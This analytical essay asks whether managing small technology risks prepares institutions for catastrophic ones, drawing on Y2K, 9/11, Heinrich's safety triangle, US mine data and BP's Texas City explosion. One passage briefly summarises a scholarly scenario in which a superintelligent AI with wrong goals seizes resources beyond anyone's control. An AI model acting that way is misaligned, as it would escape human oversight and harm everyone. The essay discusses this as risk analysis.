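# Whether managing low-stakes technology risks builds capacity for high-stakes risks

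## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

People who build, use or regulate dangerous technologies often think that managing small risks prepares an institution for large ones. A well-known example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing these programs. The share of critical systems at the main US federal departments that were ready for the date change rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent by December 1999, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The date passed with mostly minor faults.

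Twenty months later, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center. At a seminar that October, Senator Robert Bennett of Utah said that without the Y2K work "we would not have been capable of responding" (Nextgov, *Y2K prep helped terror response*, 2001). Roger Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made the milder claim that Y2K preparations had helped the country's financial system withstand the attacks (*September 11, the Federal Reserve, and the Financial System*, 2003 speech).

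The transfer claim, a general form of what Bennett and Ferguson said, is that coping with low-stakes risks makes an institution better able to cope with high-stakes ones. The worst likely outcome of a low-stakes risk is limited and recoverable, so people can correct their mistakes afterwards. The worst likely outcome of a high-stakes risk is catastrophic and may be irreversible. Existential risks are the most extreme high-stakes risks, threatening human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The capacity that supposedly carries over is whatever an institution can draw on to handle a risk: trained people, knowledge, procedures, legal powers, money, equipment and trust.

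Y2K fits these definitions only roughly. GAO put it on a list of high-risk problems in 1997, and officials worried about grounded flights and power cuts. It turned out to be low-stakes, partly because of the repairs, and unlike most dangers it had a known date. The attacks of 2001 were a catastrophe for a city and a severe shock to a financial system, but they were nowhere near existential.

The difference between the two risks also matters. In near transfer, capacity built on one risk carries over to a similar but larger one, while in far transfer it carries over to a different kind of risk. A bank that sets up a spare data centre against software faults and then uses it after an explosion shows near transfer, since in both cases the bank has lost its computers. If the same bank became better at foreseeing terrorism because it had once repaired its date fields, that would be far transfer,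 and much more surprising. Official advice tends to assume near transfer. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Grow as you learn*, tells public bodies to try AI first where staff can easily check the output and errors are unlikely to hurt anyone, so that they gain experience before using it for more consequential work. AI companies argue similarly for what they call iterative deployment, releasing increasingly capable systems in stages so that developers and society can learn from each.

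"Better able" is vague too. It could mean weakly that practice on small risks helps somewhat, or strongly that it helps so much that an institution worried about catastrophe should spend its time on small risks now rather than working on the catastrophe directly. The strong reading makes the claim interesting as policy, but most testimony about Y2K supports the weak one at best.

### Two claims that need no transfer

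Someone can want institutions to deal with small harms without believing that this prepares them for anything. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks from AI are serious, but objects to focusing only on hypothetical superhuman systems while existing ones already need governing. This position in the dispute over present and future AI risks would stand even if regulators learned nothing from present harms that helped them later, because a biased algorithm that denies people benefits should be fixed for the sake of those people.

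The other neighbouring claim is easier to mistake for transfer because it links small harms to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system with the wrong goal seizes resources and nobody can stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions build up and interact. They wear down the resilience of economies, governments and public trust until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and economic upheaval have already weakened the world when a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, false stories already circulating feed the unrest, and governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate.

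If catastrophe can come about this way, then reducing the small harms is direct prevention. A regulator who curbs market manipulation has removed part of the eventual disaster, and has done so even if the regulator's own skill never improves. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, put a related thought as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Here the hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness within human systems that makes them likely to fail, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard meets that weakness. Ordinary repairs to institutions lower vulnerability, and lowering any one of the three factors lowers the overall risk.

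In practice, people conflate the two ideas. Kasirzadeh also suggests that methods can move between kinds of risk, citing the step from interpretable models to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Researchers wanted interpretable models for fairness and accountability, and they now pursue mechanistic interpretability partly to guard against existential risk. Kasirzadeh qualifies this transfer claim by saying that researchers still have to work out what must be added to present ethical frameworks before they can cope with catastrophe. The transfer claim needs separate evidence from the accumulative hypothesis, because someone could accept that small harms add up to a collapse but doubt that handling small dangers makes anyone better at handling large ones, or the reverse.

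### The case for transfer

The fullest defence of learning from small dangers is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines two contrasting strategies. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for instance by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to recover from them. For example, a drug industry is resilient if it can invent new medicines for new diseases.

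Wildavsky argues for resilience on the grounds that people seldom know enough to rely on anticipation, which is the better strategy only when they know what the danger is, when and how it will come and how large it will be, and then act on that knowledge. Since they will be surprised, they need to be good at recovering, and Wildavsky thinks organisms and organisations can hardly become so without experience of adversity. They can get that experience through trial and error. Many people try many things, some of the trials go wrong on a small scale, and the errors show where the hazards are. A society that insists on "trial without error", allowing nothing new until someone has shown it to be safe, avoids the accidents but loses the knowledge they would have provided. Walter Olson illustrated the point in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book for the magazine Reason, with the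 example of a young footballer who runs a slight risk of a terrible injury, while a brother who never plays risks never having tested the abilities that an emergency may one day demand.

This is a version of the transfer claim, though not quite the one that most people who now use the argument want. Wildavsky trusted decentralised trial by firms, consumers and researchers, and distrusted safety regulators, so the argument doesn't directly support the idea that an agency becomes fit for catastrophes by regulating minor harms. On Wildavsky's view, the agency may be preventing trials from which everyone else would have learned. Wildavsky also granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The economist Martin Katzman, who reviewed *Searching for Safety* for the Cato Journal and had no major disagreement with it, added that good risk management involves both strategies.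 In Katzman's view, anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones, anticipation is difficult or impossible, and a general-purpose capacity to respond may be more useful. That leaves open what to do about a technology that is both unfamiliar and catastrophic when it fails, the combination that worries people most.

Some people who do worry about catastrophe also support the claim. *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* (2015), a post by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that it is not too early to work on dangers from technologies that do not yet exist, because some of what people will need takes decades to build. The post lists expertise in security policy and in the technology itself, credibility and contacts, controls on the spread of weapons, better forecasting inside governments,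 and effective organisations. It gives the example of a memo arriving in 2050 with the news that smarter-than-human AI is five years away, when nobody could build these things in the time remaining. There is still a fair case for waiting, since people will know nearer the time what form the technology takes, what would make it safer and whom they need to persuade.

This is a persuasive argument for starting early but an incomplete one for transfer, because it shows that capacity takes a long time to build without showing how best to build it. A government could train experts through exercises, fund laboratories, or write emergency legislation without managing any low-stakes risks. The transfer claim also requires that handling real but minor problems builds capacity better than these alternatives, or that it is the only way of building capacity that anyone will fund.

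There is some reason to believe the part of the claim about payment. In *Y2K plans aided recovery*, a risk manager named McCarthy told Computerworld that a company asked to fund a contingency plan for two aeroplanes hitting its building would have declined. But Y2K had moved contingency planning from the computer department to the boardroom. Executives were willing to pay to prepare for a dull and certain problem, and some of what they bought was useful in a disaster they would have refused to consider.

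### Five routes by which capacity could carry over

The most obvious way managing low-stakes risks could build capacity is by giving people experience. Someone who has run a response to a minor emergency knows whom to call, which reports to distrust and how long things really take, and much of this never gets into a manual. *Years Before 9/11, WTC Security Experts Prepared for Y2K*, from the 9/11 Memorial Museum, includes recollections of Richard Rescorla, a security expert whose Y2K preparations others later credited with saving lives in the attacks. But this knowledge can be lost when people retire, change jobs or die.

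Procedures last longer. GAO recommended that agencies keep several practices after Y2K: complete inventories of their computer systems, better testing, independent reviews, and plans for continuing work when a system fails. A plan for working without computers is useful largely regardless of why they stopped, while an inventory of date fields is useful for little except date problems. Procedures therefore vary greatly in how well they apply to other risks, depending on what each assumes about the danger.

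Legal powers and standing organisations are a third route, and the Federal Reserve is an unusually clear example. It lends to commercial banks every day through its "discount window" to cover small shortages of cash. On 12 September 2001 it lent about 46 billion dollars this way, more than two hundred times the daily average of the month before. It was using a power it already exercised, on a much larger scale, so it needed no new law or office. Organisations can also lapse between emergencies. Bennett recalled that the federal government dismantled its Y2K command centre in Washington once the date had passed, whereas New York City kept its own and used it during the attacks of 11 September.

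Monitoring set up for routine purposes can reveal an emergency. Before the September 11 attacks, the Federal Reserve accounts that banks use to pay one another held a total of about 13 billion dollars. In the days afterwards the total passed 120 billion, because some banks could not move money out. A few banks held most of the money while others were far short, and officials could see this in the routine balance records. However, such monitoring only detects what its designers chose to count.

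Trust builds slowly, through dealings that are mostly low-stakes. Ferguson said that relationships with other regulators and foreign central banks, formed well before the crisis, made coordination easier, but that the officials would still have reached decisions without them, though perhaps later and with less information. The Federal Reserve agreed to swap currencies with its foreign counterparts. The European Central Bank could draw as much as 50 billion dollars and the Bank of England 30 billion, while the Bank of Canada got a higher limit on an arrangement it already had.

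Money, general legal powers and personal trust seem best suited to far transfer, since none is tied closely to the cause of a crisis. Procedures and monitoring seem better suited to near transfer. This ordering is only a guess based on how they work, and one banking crisis is not enough evidence to settle it.

### The case against transfer

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the classic statement of the opposite view. Bostrom observes that human intuitions and institutions developed around dangers such as wild animals, car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes, the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the two world wars. These dangers happened repeatedly or left survivors, and people adjusted by trial and error. Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience can't work for an existential risk, because the outcome is extinction. People have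 to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever occurred.

Bostrom then argues that humanity cannot necessarily rely on the institutions, moral norms, social attitudes or security policies that developed from managing other sorts of risk, and this part of his argument bears on the transfer claim. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so people may find it hard to take one seriously, and their fear is probably out of proportion to the threat. Incentives are also a problem, because reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone gains from such goods whether or not they contribute, and markets tend to supply too little of them. A national agency that has learned to protect its country's citizens from faulty products has had no practice at persuading rival states to share the cost of protecting everyone.

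The first step, that nobody can learn from their own extinction, is close to a truth of logic. A defender of transfer can accept it, because the learning was always supposed to come from smaller events. The second step, that institutions formed by smaller events will prove unreliable, is a claim about how institutions behave. It could be false, or true of only some institutions, and Bostrom's wording ("cannot necessarily rely") leaves room for that. The disagreement with Wildavsky is about this second step, and it is sharpest for dangers that are both unfamiliar and irreversible. People can't easily anticipate a danger they know little about, or bounce back from one that is irreversible, so each writer has a good argument against the other's remedy.

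Managing low-stakes risks might build a general skill at learning even if no particular lesson carries over, but James Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* gives a reason to doubt this. Burton draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of "learning to learn", or deutero-learning. Trial and error takes a lot of effort, and organisms reduce that effort by forming habits. After solving many problems of a certain class, they no longer have to start afresh on each new one. But these habits come from trial and error on problems in that class, and there has been none for existential catastrophe. Burton describes the task as getting the benefits of learning to learn without the experience that normally produces it.

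Bateson also noticed that habits save effort because people do not examine them. An organisation with a long, successful record of managing small risks has many such habits, and the better they have worked, the less reason anyone has had to examine them. This is efficient if a new danger is of the same kind as the old ones. If it only appears to be, the organisation may be slower than an inexperienced one to see the difference.

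### Learning from smaller versions

The natural reply to Bostrom is that people can learn about a danger without suffering it in full, from smaller versions such as a contained outbreak, an accident that stays inside the laboratory, or a system that misbehaves while it is still too weak to do much harm. Burton offers some support for this reply while arguing for something else. Bostrom sorts catastrophes into terminal and non-terminal, and Burton worries that this encourages people to think of each as a single event that either happens or does not, when any real catastrophe would be the outcome of a long process. People may be able to observe the earlier stages of that process and intervene.

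The reply rests on assumptions that do not always hold. Smaller versions of the large event have to exist and come first, with enough time in between for people to learn the lesson and act on it. For AI, whether there is enough time depends on whether progress is gradual enough for institutions to adapt or comes in jumps, a question that *AI as Normal Technology* raises at the start. Someone also has to notice the small event and interpret it correctly, which depends partly on politics and budgets.

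The small version must also resemble the large one in the respects that matter, and size alone can change those. Rae Zimmerman, who directed an institute for the study of civil infrastructure at New York University, gave an example in a lecture reported in MIT News's *Y2K readiness helped New York after 9/11* (2002). Before 9/11, the telephone companies Verizon and AT&T had each lost equipment, but never at the same time. A company that has practised on single failures has usually done so while everyone else's network was working. Service still recovered quickly after 9/11, and Zimmerman gave some of the credit to backup systems installed for Y2K.

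Few events near the top of the scale have happened, so there is very little to learn from. In *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the worst events on record to assess whether civilisation would recover from one that killed hundreds of millions. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population, and the Second World War 2 to 4 per cent. Only the Black Death of the fourteenth century was far worse, and society was so different then that its lessons are hard to apply now. GiveWell concluded that past experience gives little reason for confidence about an event of unprecedented severity. The same post acknowledges that catastrophes short of extinction may be easier to think about and prepare for, which favours starting with them. But reasoning from minor accidents to extinction means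 extrapolating across a wide range of severity with almost no observations.

### How practice could do harm

Practice on small risks could be useless for large ones, or it could leave an institution less prepared for them than if it had never practised.

One way is false reassurance, in which people become less vigilant after getting through small risks without serious harm. Near misses, events that did little or no harm but could have done much more with worse luck, are especially ambiguous because people can read them as a warning or as proof that their defences work. Bennett thought Americans were wrongly reassured by the bomb that terrorists set off beneath the World Trade Center in 1993. It "didn't kill enough people", he said, and so it "lulled us" into thinking there would be no repetition. Bostrom describes a more abstract form of the error. Only survivors can look back on their record,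 so any observer would find a long history without extinction, however fragile the species had been. Bostrom warns against inferring from that history that humanity is resilient. An unprecedented event, one much larger than any the institution or community has experienced, can therefore arrive when confidence is at its highest.

Practice can also leave an institution with habits suited to the wrong problem. *Retrieval, Resilience, and Wild Planning*, an essay on the website Resilience, argues that quantifying an expected danger focuses preparation on it and can increase vulnerability to unexpected ones. Zimmerman made a similar observation about New York, which qualifies the praise for Y2K preparations. Planners had designed the city's infrastructure for comfort, convenience, environmental soundness and protection against storms and power cuts. The redundant systems helped, but in Zimmerman's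 view those design criteria were no longer enough after the attacks.

Diverted attention is harder to see, because nothing goes visibly wrong. Staff, money and political interest are limited, so a government busy with manageable problems may never get to the unmanageable one. Liu and colleagues describe how a simple fix can become a symbolic action that officials seize on when they lack the will for more demanding change, creating a false sense of security. Their examples, however, are narrow technical remedies for spectacular dangers, such as subsidies for AI safety research, and the work neglected is the slow repair of institutions. Attention can therefore be diverted in either direction. The claim that a given low-stakes programme takes staff, money or attention away from high-stakes work needs evidence, and in the case of Y2K, boardroom interest may well have increased the total available.

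### What a good test needs

A convincing test of the transfer claim needs measurements, made during the low-stakes phase, of how much practice an institution had, what it learned, and whether its handling of small risks improved. If it did not improve, there was no capacity to transfer, and a later failure is weak evidence about the claim. Y2K meets this requirement fairly well because of the readiness figures, but those figures describe computer systems. For wider lessons, GAO relied on a meeting of 22 participants and on documents from other bodies, including formal accounts of lessons learned from nine of the 24 main departments and agencies. It said it had not assessed whether the agencies' accounts were valid.

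The evidence must also include a later, larger event and a measure of how well the institution coped, adjusted for the event's severity. The measure could be deaths, days of lost service or speed of response, provided the researcher chooses it before looking at the result. A prediction made before a disaster is stronger evidence than testimony afterwards, because people who have just been through a disaster look for reasons why earlier efforts were worthwhile. A year before the attacks, GAO predicted that Y2K practices could help protect critical infrastructure, though it was thinking mainly of computer security. For existential risks, nobody would be left to measure how well institutions coped with the worst outcome, so any evidence has to be extrapolated from smaller events.

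The clearest gap in the Y2K story is the lack of a comparison group. Saying that the preparations helped means that things would have gone worse without them, and the best way to find out is to look at similar institutions that faced the same large event without the practice. Neither Bennett nor Ferguson offered such a comparison. The strong reading of the claim requires a comparison with institutions that spent the same money preparing for catastrophe directly, because doing better than an institution that did nothing would not show that small risks were the right place to start.

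Even with a comparison group, stronger institutions may simply be better at both. A rich, well-run bank repairs its software on time and also has good backup sites, and neither need have caused the other. Suppose that performance in the large event, *P*, depends on prior experience with small risks, *E*, and on general quality, *Q*:

*P* = *a* + *bE* + *cQ*

The transfer claim is that *b* is greater than zero, though false reassurance could make *b* negative. An observer who compares institutions by experience without accounting for *Q* will estimate *b* + *cd* instead of *b*, where *d* is the amount by which quality tends to rise with each unit of experience. If better institutions also seek out more practice, *d* is positive and the comparison overstates *b*, so it can show a benefit where none exists. The comparison can also understate *b*, because badly run organisations have more small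 accidents and therefore more opportunities to practise.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing an institution with its own earlier record, or with others that had similar wealth and competence before the practice began. Cases in which the practice came by bad luck are better still, because when a small emergency happens to hit one place and not its neighbour, which of them gets the practice does not depend on which was stronger. Researchers can also trace what is supposed to have carried over by checking whether the trained staff were still there, whether anyone opened the plan, and whether the command centre was in use on the day.

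## Workplace injuries and major industrial accidents

Minor injuries are common in factories and mines, deaths are much rarer, and employers in many countries must count both. Industrial safety is therefore a good place to look for the comparisons missing from the Y2K case. Many safety managers have long believed that controlling small accidents prevents large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company in Connecticut, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a "safety triangle" with the major injury at the top.

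The triangle combines two ideas. One is that small and large accidents occur in a regular ratio. The other is that they have the same causes, so that preventing the small ones prevents the large ones too. Only the idea of shared causes promises any protection, and it does not follow from the ratio. Suppose a workplace has several kinds of hazard, with *N*ₖ accidents a year of kind *k*, each with a probability *p*ₖ of killing someone. The expected number of deaths is then

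*D* = *p*₁*N*₁ + *p*₂*N*₂ + *p*₃*N*₃ + …

The chance of dying is close to zero for a strained back, but not for a fall from a roof. A company that halves every kind of accident therefore halves its expected deaths. If it instead halves the total by eliminating strains and cut fingers, expected deaths hardly change, even if its accidents in earlier years perfectly fit the accident triangle's fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths.

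### What Heinrich counted

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original files are lost. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, could compare only the book's four editions, and found that they disagree. In the first, all 330 accidents have the same cause. In the second they are only "of the same kind", and in the third they also involve the same person. Manuele, a retired safety consultant, gives the example of a building worker who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. This worker would have a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt under Heinrich's ratio.

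Heinrich also defined "major injury" broadly, as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and noted that most of these were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. The original triangle therefore related bruises and stumbles to injuries that needed more than first aid. People who now put a death at the top of the triangle are making a claim about higher stakes than Heinrich did.

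Later researchers found different ratios from Heinrich's. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, compares several, including British figures from the 1990s. In construction, there were 56 lesser injuries and 3,569 accidents without injury for every injury serious enough to report to the authorities. In food manufacturing, there were 5 and 48. Rebbitt abandons the idea of a universal ratio but thinks it is useful for a company to track its own, since an odd result may be a sign that people are not reporting accidents. The variation is evidence against Heinrich's numbers, but it is weak evidence about whether minor and serious accidents share causes. To test that, researchers need to follow individual workplaces over time.

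### Deaths in US mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, compared each mine's incidents in one year with whether anyone died there the next, using data on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. The comparison was possible because US mines must report injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal regulator. Nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, and about a fifth were coal mines. The study found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. A year with several deaths counted once, so that a single disaster would not dominate the results.

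They reported the results as odds ratios. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds ratio here is the factor by which the odds of a fatal year change with each additional incident in the year before, and a ratio of 1 means no association. For a single type of incident the model is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *B*₀ + *B*₁*N*

where *N* is the number of incidents in the previous year and the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power *B*₁. Take a mine whose odds of a fatal year are 1 to 100, or a chance of about 1 per cent. An odds ratio of 6.63 raises the odds to 6.63 to 100, a chance of about 6.2 per cent. An odds ratio of 1.02 leaves the chance at about 1 per cent.

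Yorio and Moore first tested each type of incident separately, then put all four types into one model along with the hours worked at the mine.

| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, tested separately | Odds ratio, with the other types and hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
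| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The fall from 6.63 to 1.37 is the most important result. Large mines have more accidents of every kind, including fatal ones, so a disabling injury is partly a sign that a mine has many workers. In the combined model, the odds of a fatal year roughly doubled with each 2.7-fold increase in hours worked. Size distorts this comparison as general quality could in the equation for *P* above. Yorio and Moore report both sets of results because adjusting for size may also hide some of the real effect.

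They estimate from the separate tests that about 83 incidents without injury match the effect of one disabling injury. This estimate adds the increases together, but odds ratios multiply in their model. Because 1.08 raised to the 25th power exceeds 6.63, about 25 incidents would be enough.

Lost-time injuries predicted deaths less well than injuries that involved no lost working days, the reverse of what the triangle implies. Yorio and Moore found a pattern closer to the triangle when they grouped mines by total days lost. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal year compared with mines that lost none. However, they chose these groups after trying various others on the same data, which makes the result less convincing.

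Even the incidents without injury were dangerous. Mines have to report events such as roof falls, explosions, fires and people being trapped for half an hour, and about three-quarters of these incidents were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. Any of these falls might have killed someone standing underneath. The link between the incidents without injury and later deaths is therefore evidence about near misses from a deadly hazard, and gives little reason to think that counting minor injuries such as grazes would help.

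The pattern also changed when the researchers looked at other years. In *Lagging or leading*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, a sample that overlapped with the earlier one. They tested each type of incident separately and adjusted for hours worked each time. Disabling injuries, the best predictor in the earlier study, no longer predicted deaths significantly. Lost-time injuries now did, with an odds ratio of 1.02, as did other reportable injuries (1.04) and near misses (1.03). Only near misses were significant in both studies after adjustment. Reports of near misses also rose by 67 per cent in the year after a death, perhaps because people had become more willing to report them.

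None of this shows that cutting minor injuries cuts deaths. A mine with weak rock overhead will have more roof falls, both those that miss everyone and those that kill. Giving miners better gloves will reduce hand injuries but not roof falls. Managers can also lower the number of recorded injuries by discouraging reports, without removing any hazard. Yorio and Moore still conclude that fewer lesser incidents should mean fewer deaths, though in an unknown proportion. That is plausible for roof falls, but they did not compare mines that had reduced minor injuries with similar mines that had not. Yorio and colleagues are more cautious in the later paper, where they write that prediction is not the same as causation.

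These results also don't directly test the transfer claim, because an accident count measures how much went wrong at a mine, not how much anyone there learned from it. After accounting for size, mines with more accidents had slightly more deaths the next year, which suggests that having accidents is not enough to make a mine safer. Yorio and colleagues suggest that frequent minor events could still help by giving a company practice in investigating and correcting faults, and by convincing workers that managers take safety seriously. This could reduce deaths even where minor events and deaths have different causes. The mine databases don't record either effect, so the suggestion remains untested.

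### Sprains and deaths

Critics mainly object that most workplace deaths have different causes from most minor injuries. Michael Taubitz, global safety director of General Motors in the late 1980s, noticed that the exposures behind deaths at the company had nothing to do with strains and other reportable injuries. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he recalls that the triangle was "a huge barrier" to persuading senior managers of this, because they believed that deaths would disappear once minor injuries were close to zero. His account is a recollection without figures, but it fits the 2000–2012 mine records analysed in *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020). Handling materials accounted for 34 per cent of lost-time injuries in those records but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Vehicles, conveyors and other powered haulage caused 29 per cent of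 deaths but only 10 per cent of lost-time injuries.

If causes differ this much, minor injuries can fall without deaths falling at the same rate, and this has happened in the United States. Martin and Black (2015) report in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* that the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries fell by 51 per cent over fifteen years, while the rate of deaths fell by 25.5 per cent. Manuele found a similar gap in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above 50,000 dollars fell only about a fifth as much as those below 2,000. Poor reporting of minor injuries could explain part of such gaps. It might also help explain a finding, cited by Yorio and colleagues, that US states with low rates of non-fatal injury tend to have high death rates.

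Martin and Black also examined cases from seven multinational companies, in industries from catering to mining. They judged that 21 per cent of reported cases could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone if repeated, ranging from 10 to 36 per cent across companies. They then compared the causes of 55 cases that were serious, or could have been, with those of 35 that could not. Failures in life-saving rules, such as those for working at height or isolating machinery, accounted for 42 per cent of the serious group and none of the others. Ordinary human factors unconnected with such rules accounted for 11 per cent of the serious group and 74 per cent of the rest.

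The contrast is probably too sharp. The researchers judged how dangerous a case was from the same written account they used to identify its cause, and anyone who reads that a machine was not isolated will tend to call the case potentially fatal. They also left out fires and explosions that killed several people, so their results cannot be applied directly to disasters. But their main point holds even if the difference in causes is modest. If four in five reported cases could never have killed anyone, a company could eliminate all of them without reducing the risk of death.

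Some evidence supports Heinrich. Yorio and Moore mention a study of British railways that found consistent causes behind minor and severe events. Safety researcher Linda Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which Yorio and colleagues describe, helps reconcile the two sides. She found that frequent, less severe incidents provided information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. For example, a small fall from a ladder can teach people about fatal falls, but not about gas leaks. This supports near transfer but not far transfer.

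### Texas City

A single death at work is a limited harm compared with the catastrophes the transfer claim is about. Refinery accidents come somewhat closer, since one failure can kill many people, including neighbours. The panel that BP set up to review its US refineries distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can release dangerous material or energy.

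The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 was a process accident. Operators restarting a unit pumped too much flammable liquid into a tall distillation tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system displayed 7.9 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The tower's relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Managers had allowed occupied trailers dangerously close to the unit.

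BP succeeded in reducing small risks. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, found that the company had emphasised personal safety and significantly improved it. It also found that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, and that this contributed to "a false sense of confidence". The panel found apparent complacency about serious process risks at all five of BP's US refineries, so the problem was not limited to the one that exploded.

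The Chemical Safety Board linked this confidence to a decision not to intervene further at Texas City. BP's head of health and safety for refining said that executives had considered doing so but did not because personal injury rates had improved. They had serious warnings. Three people had died at the refinery in 2004, and ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the Board's figure of 23 deaths there in the thirty years before the disaster. The refinery's own safety plan included a warning on 15 March 2005 that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the tower overflowed, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in the year so far might be the best ever.

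These documents were written before the explosion, so hindsight did not shape them. Others from the same period suggest why managers paid more attention to injuries than to the risk of catastrophe. In a survey shortly before the disaster, workers described managers as "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants who ran the survey explained that injuries affected how managers were judged while they were in post, whereas neglected equipment might not fail until after they had left. BP's bonuses and performance contracts rewarded good injury figures. Its executives had also asked for a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005, and the refinery manager got less than half of it reversed.

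The US workplace safety regulator relied on injury rates too. It focused its inspections on sites with high rates and carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The regulator's skill at finding sites with frequent injuries did little to help it find a refinery at risk of an explosion.

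BP could have learned from smaller events before the disaster. In the previous five years, operators had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half of them the level stayed there for over an hour. The vent system had also been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These were smaller versions of the disaster, which a defender of the transfer claim would want a company to learn from. BP mostly did not examine them and put its effort into small accidents of a different kind. A British investigation of accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had already told the company that personal injury figures were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

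Texas City is therefore strong evidence that success in personal safety does not always carry over to process safety and can produce false reassurance. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because investigators studied BP after a disaster but did not study refineries that had equally good injury rates and never exploded. It also does not show that work on personal safety was itself harmful. If executives had treated the injury rate as a measure only of slips and falls, they would have had one less reason not to intervene.

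The explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people on 20 April 2010. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. BP's internal investigation, which Manuele quotes, described a linked series of mechanical failures, human judgments and faults in design and teamwork, and could not identify any single action that caused the accident. A count of workers' injuries would not have revealed such a combination. The case is less informative than Texas City because it shows only that a good injury record does not guarantee that a disaster won't happen, whereas the Texas City investigators also described how the record affected what executives did.

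### Picking out the events that could have killed

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's executives to use new indicators of safety. For process safety, these include whether the company inspects equipment on time and whether it corrects the faults it finds, as well as near misses such as an overfilled tower. Managers can use such measures to spot a deteriorating plant before anyone is hurt.

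The management of ordinary workplace accidents is changing in a similar way. Safety staff pick out the minor events that could have killed someone and investigate them as seriously as a death, instead of treating all minor events as equally informative. Martin and Black compare two people who each break a foot, one by stepping on a stone in a car park and the other when a forklift truck runs over it. The two cases look identical in US injury logs, so Martin and Black propose an extra column to mark the second as potentially fatal. Manuele, a strong critic of the triangle, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a lot of energy is involved, as with vehicles and electricity.

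Some evidence suggests that people can recognise these events. In Martin and Black's study, reviewers agreed on whether a case was potentially fatal more than 90 per cent of the time. They also judged that interviews or observation could have revealed the warning signs beforehand in 87 per cent of a sample of 55 serious or potentially serious cases. The Construction Industry Institute found that the precursors of deaths and severe injuries on building sites were indistinguishable from those of high-energy near misses, and that mathematical models based on precursors could predict such events. Both results support learning from small events that share a hazard with the large ones.

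After recognising a dangerous event, a company still has to spend money on removing the danger. By the end of 2004, Texas City's managers had resolved only a third of the corrective actions from process safety investigations. The method also depends on minor incidents preceding deaths and on someone reporting them. Powered haulage, the leading cause of death in the US mines, accounted for less than half a per cent of recorded near misses, probably because the list of events that mines must report includes roof falls and hoist failures but not a truck that narrowly misses a worker.

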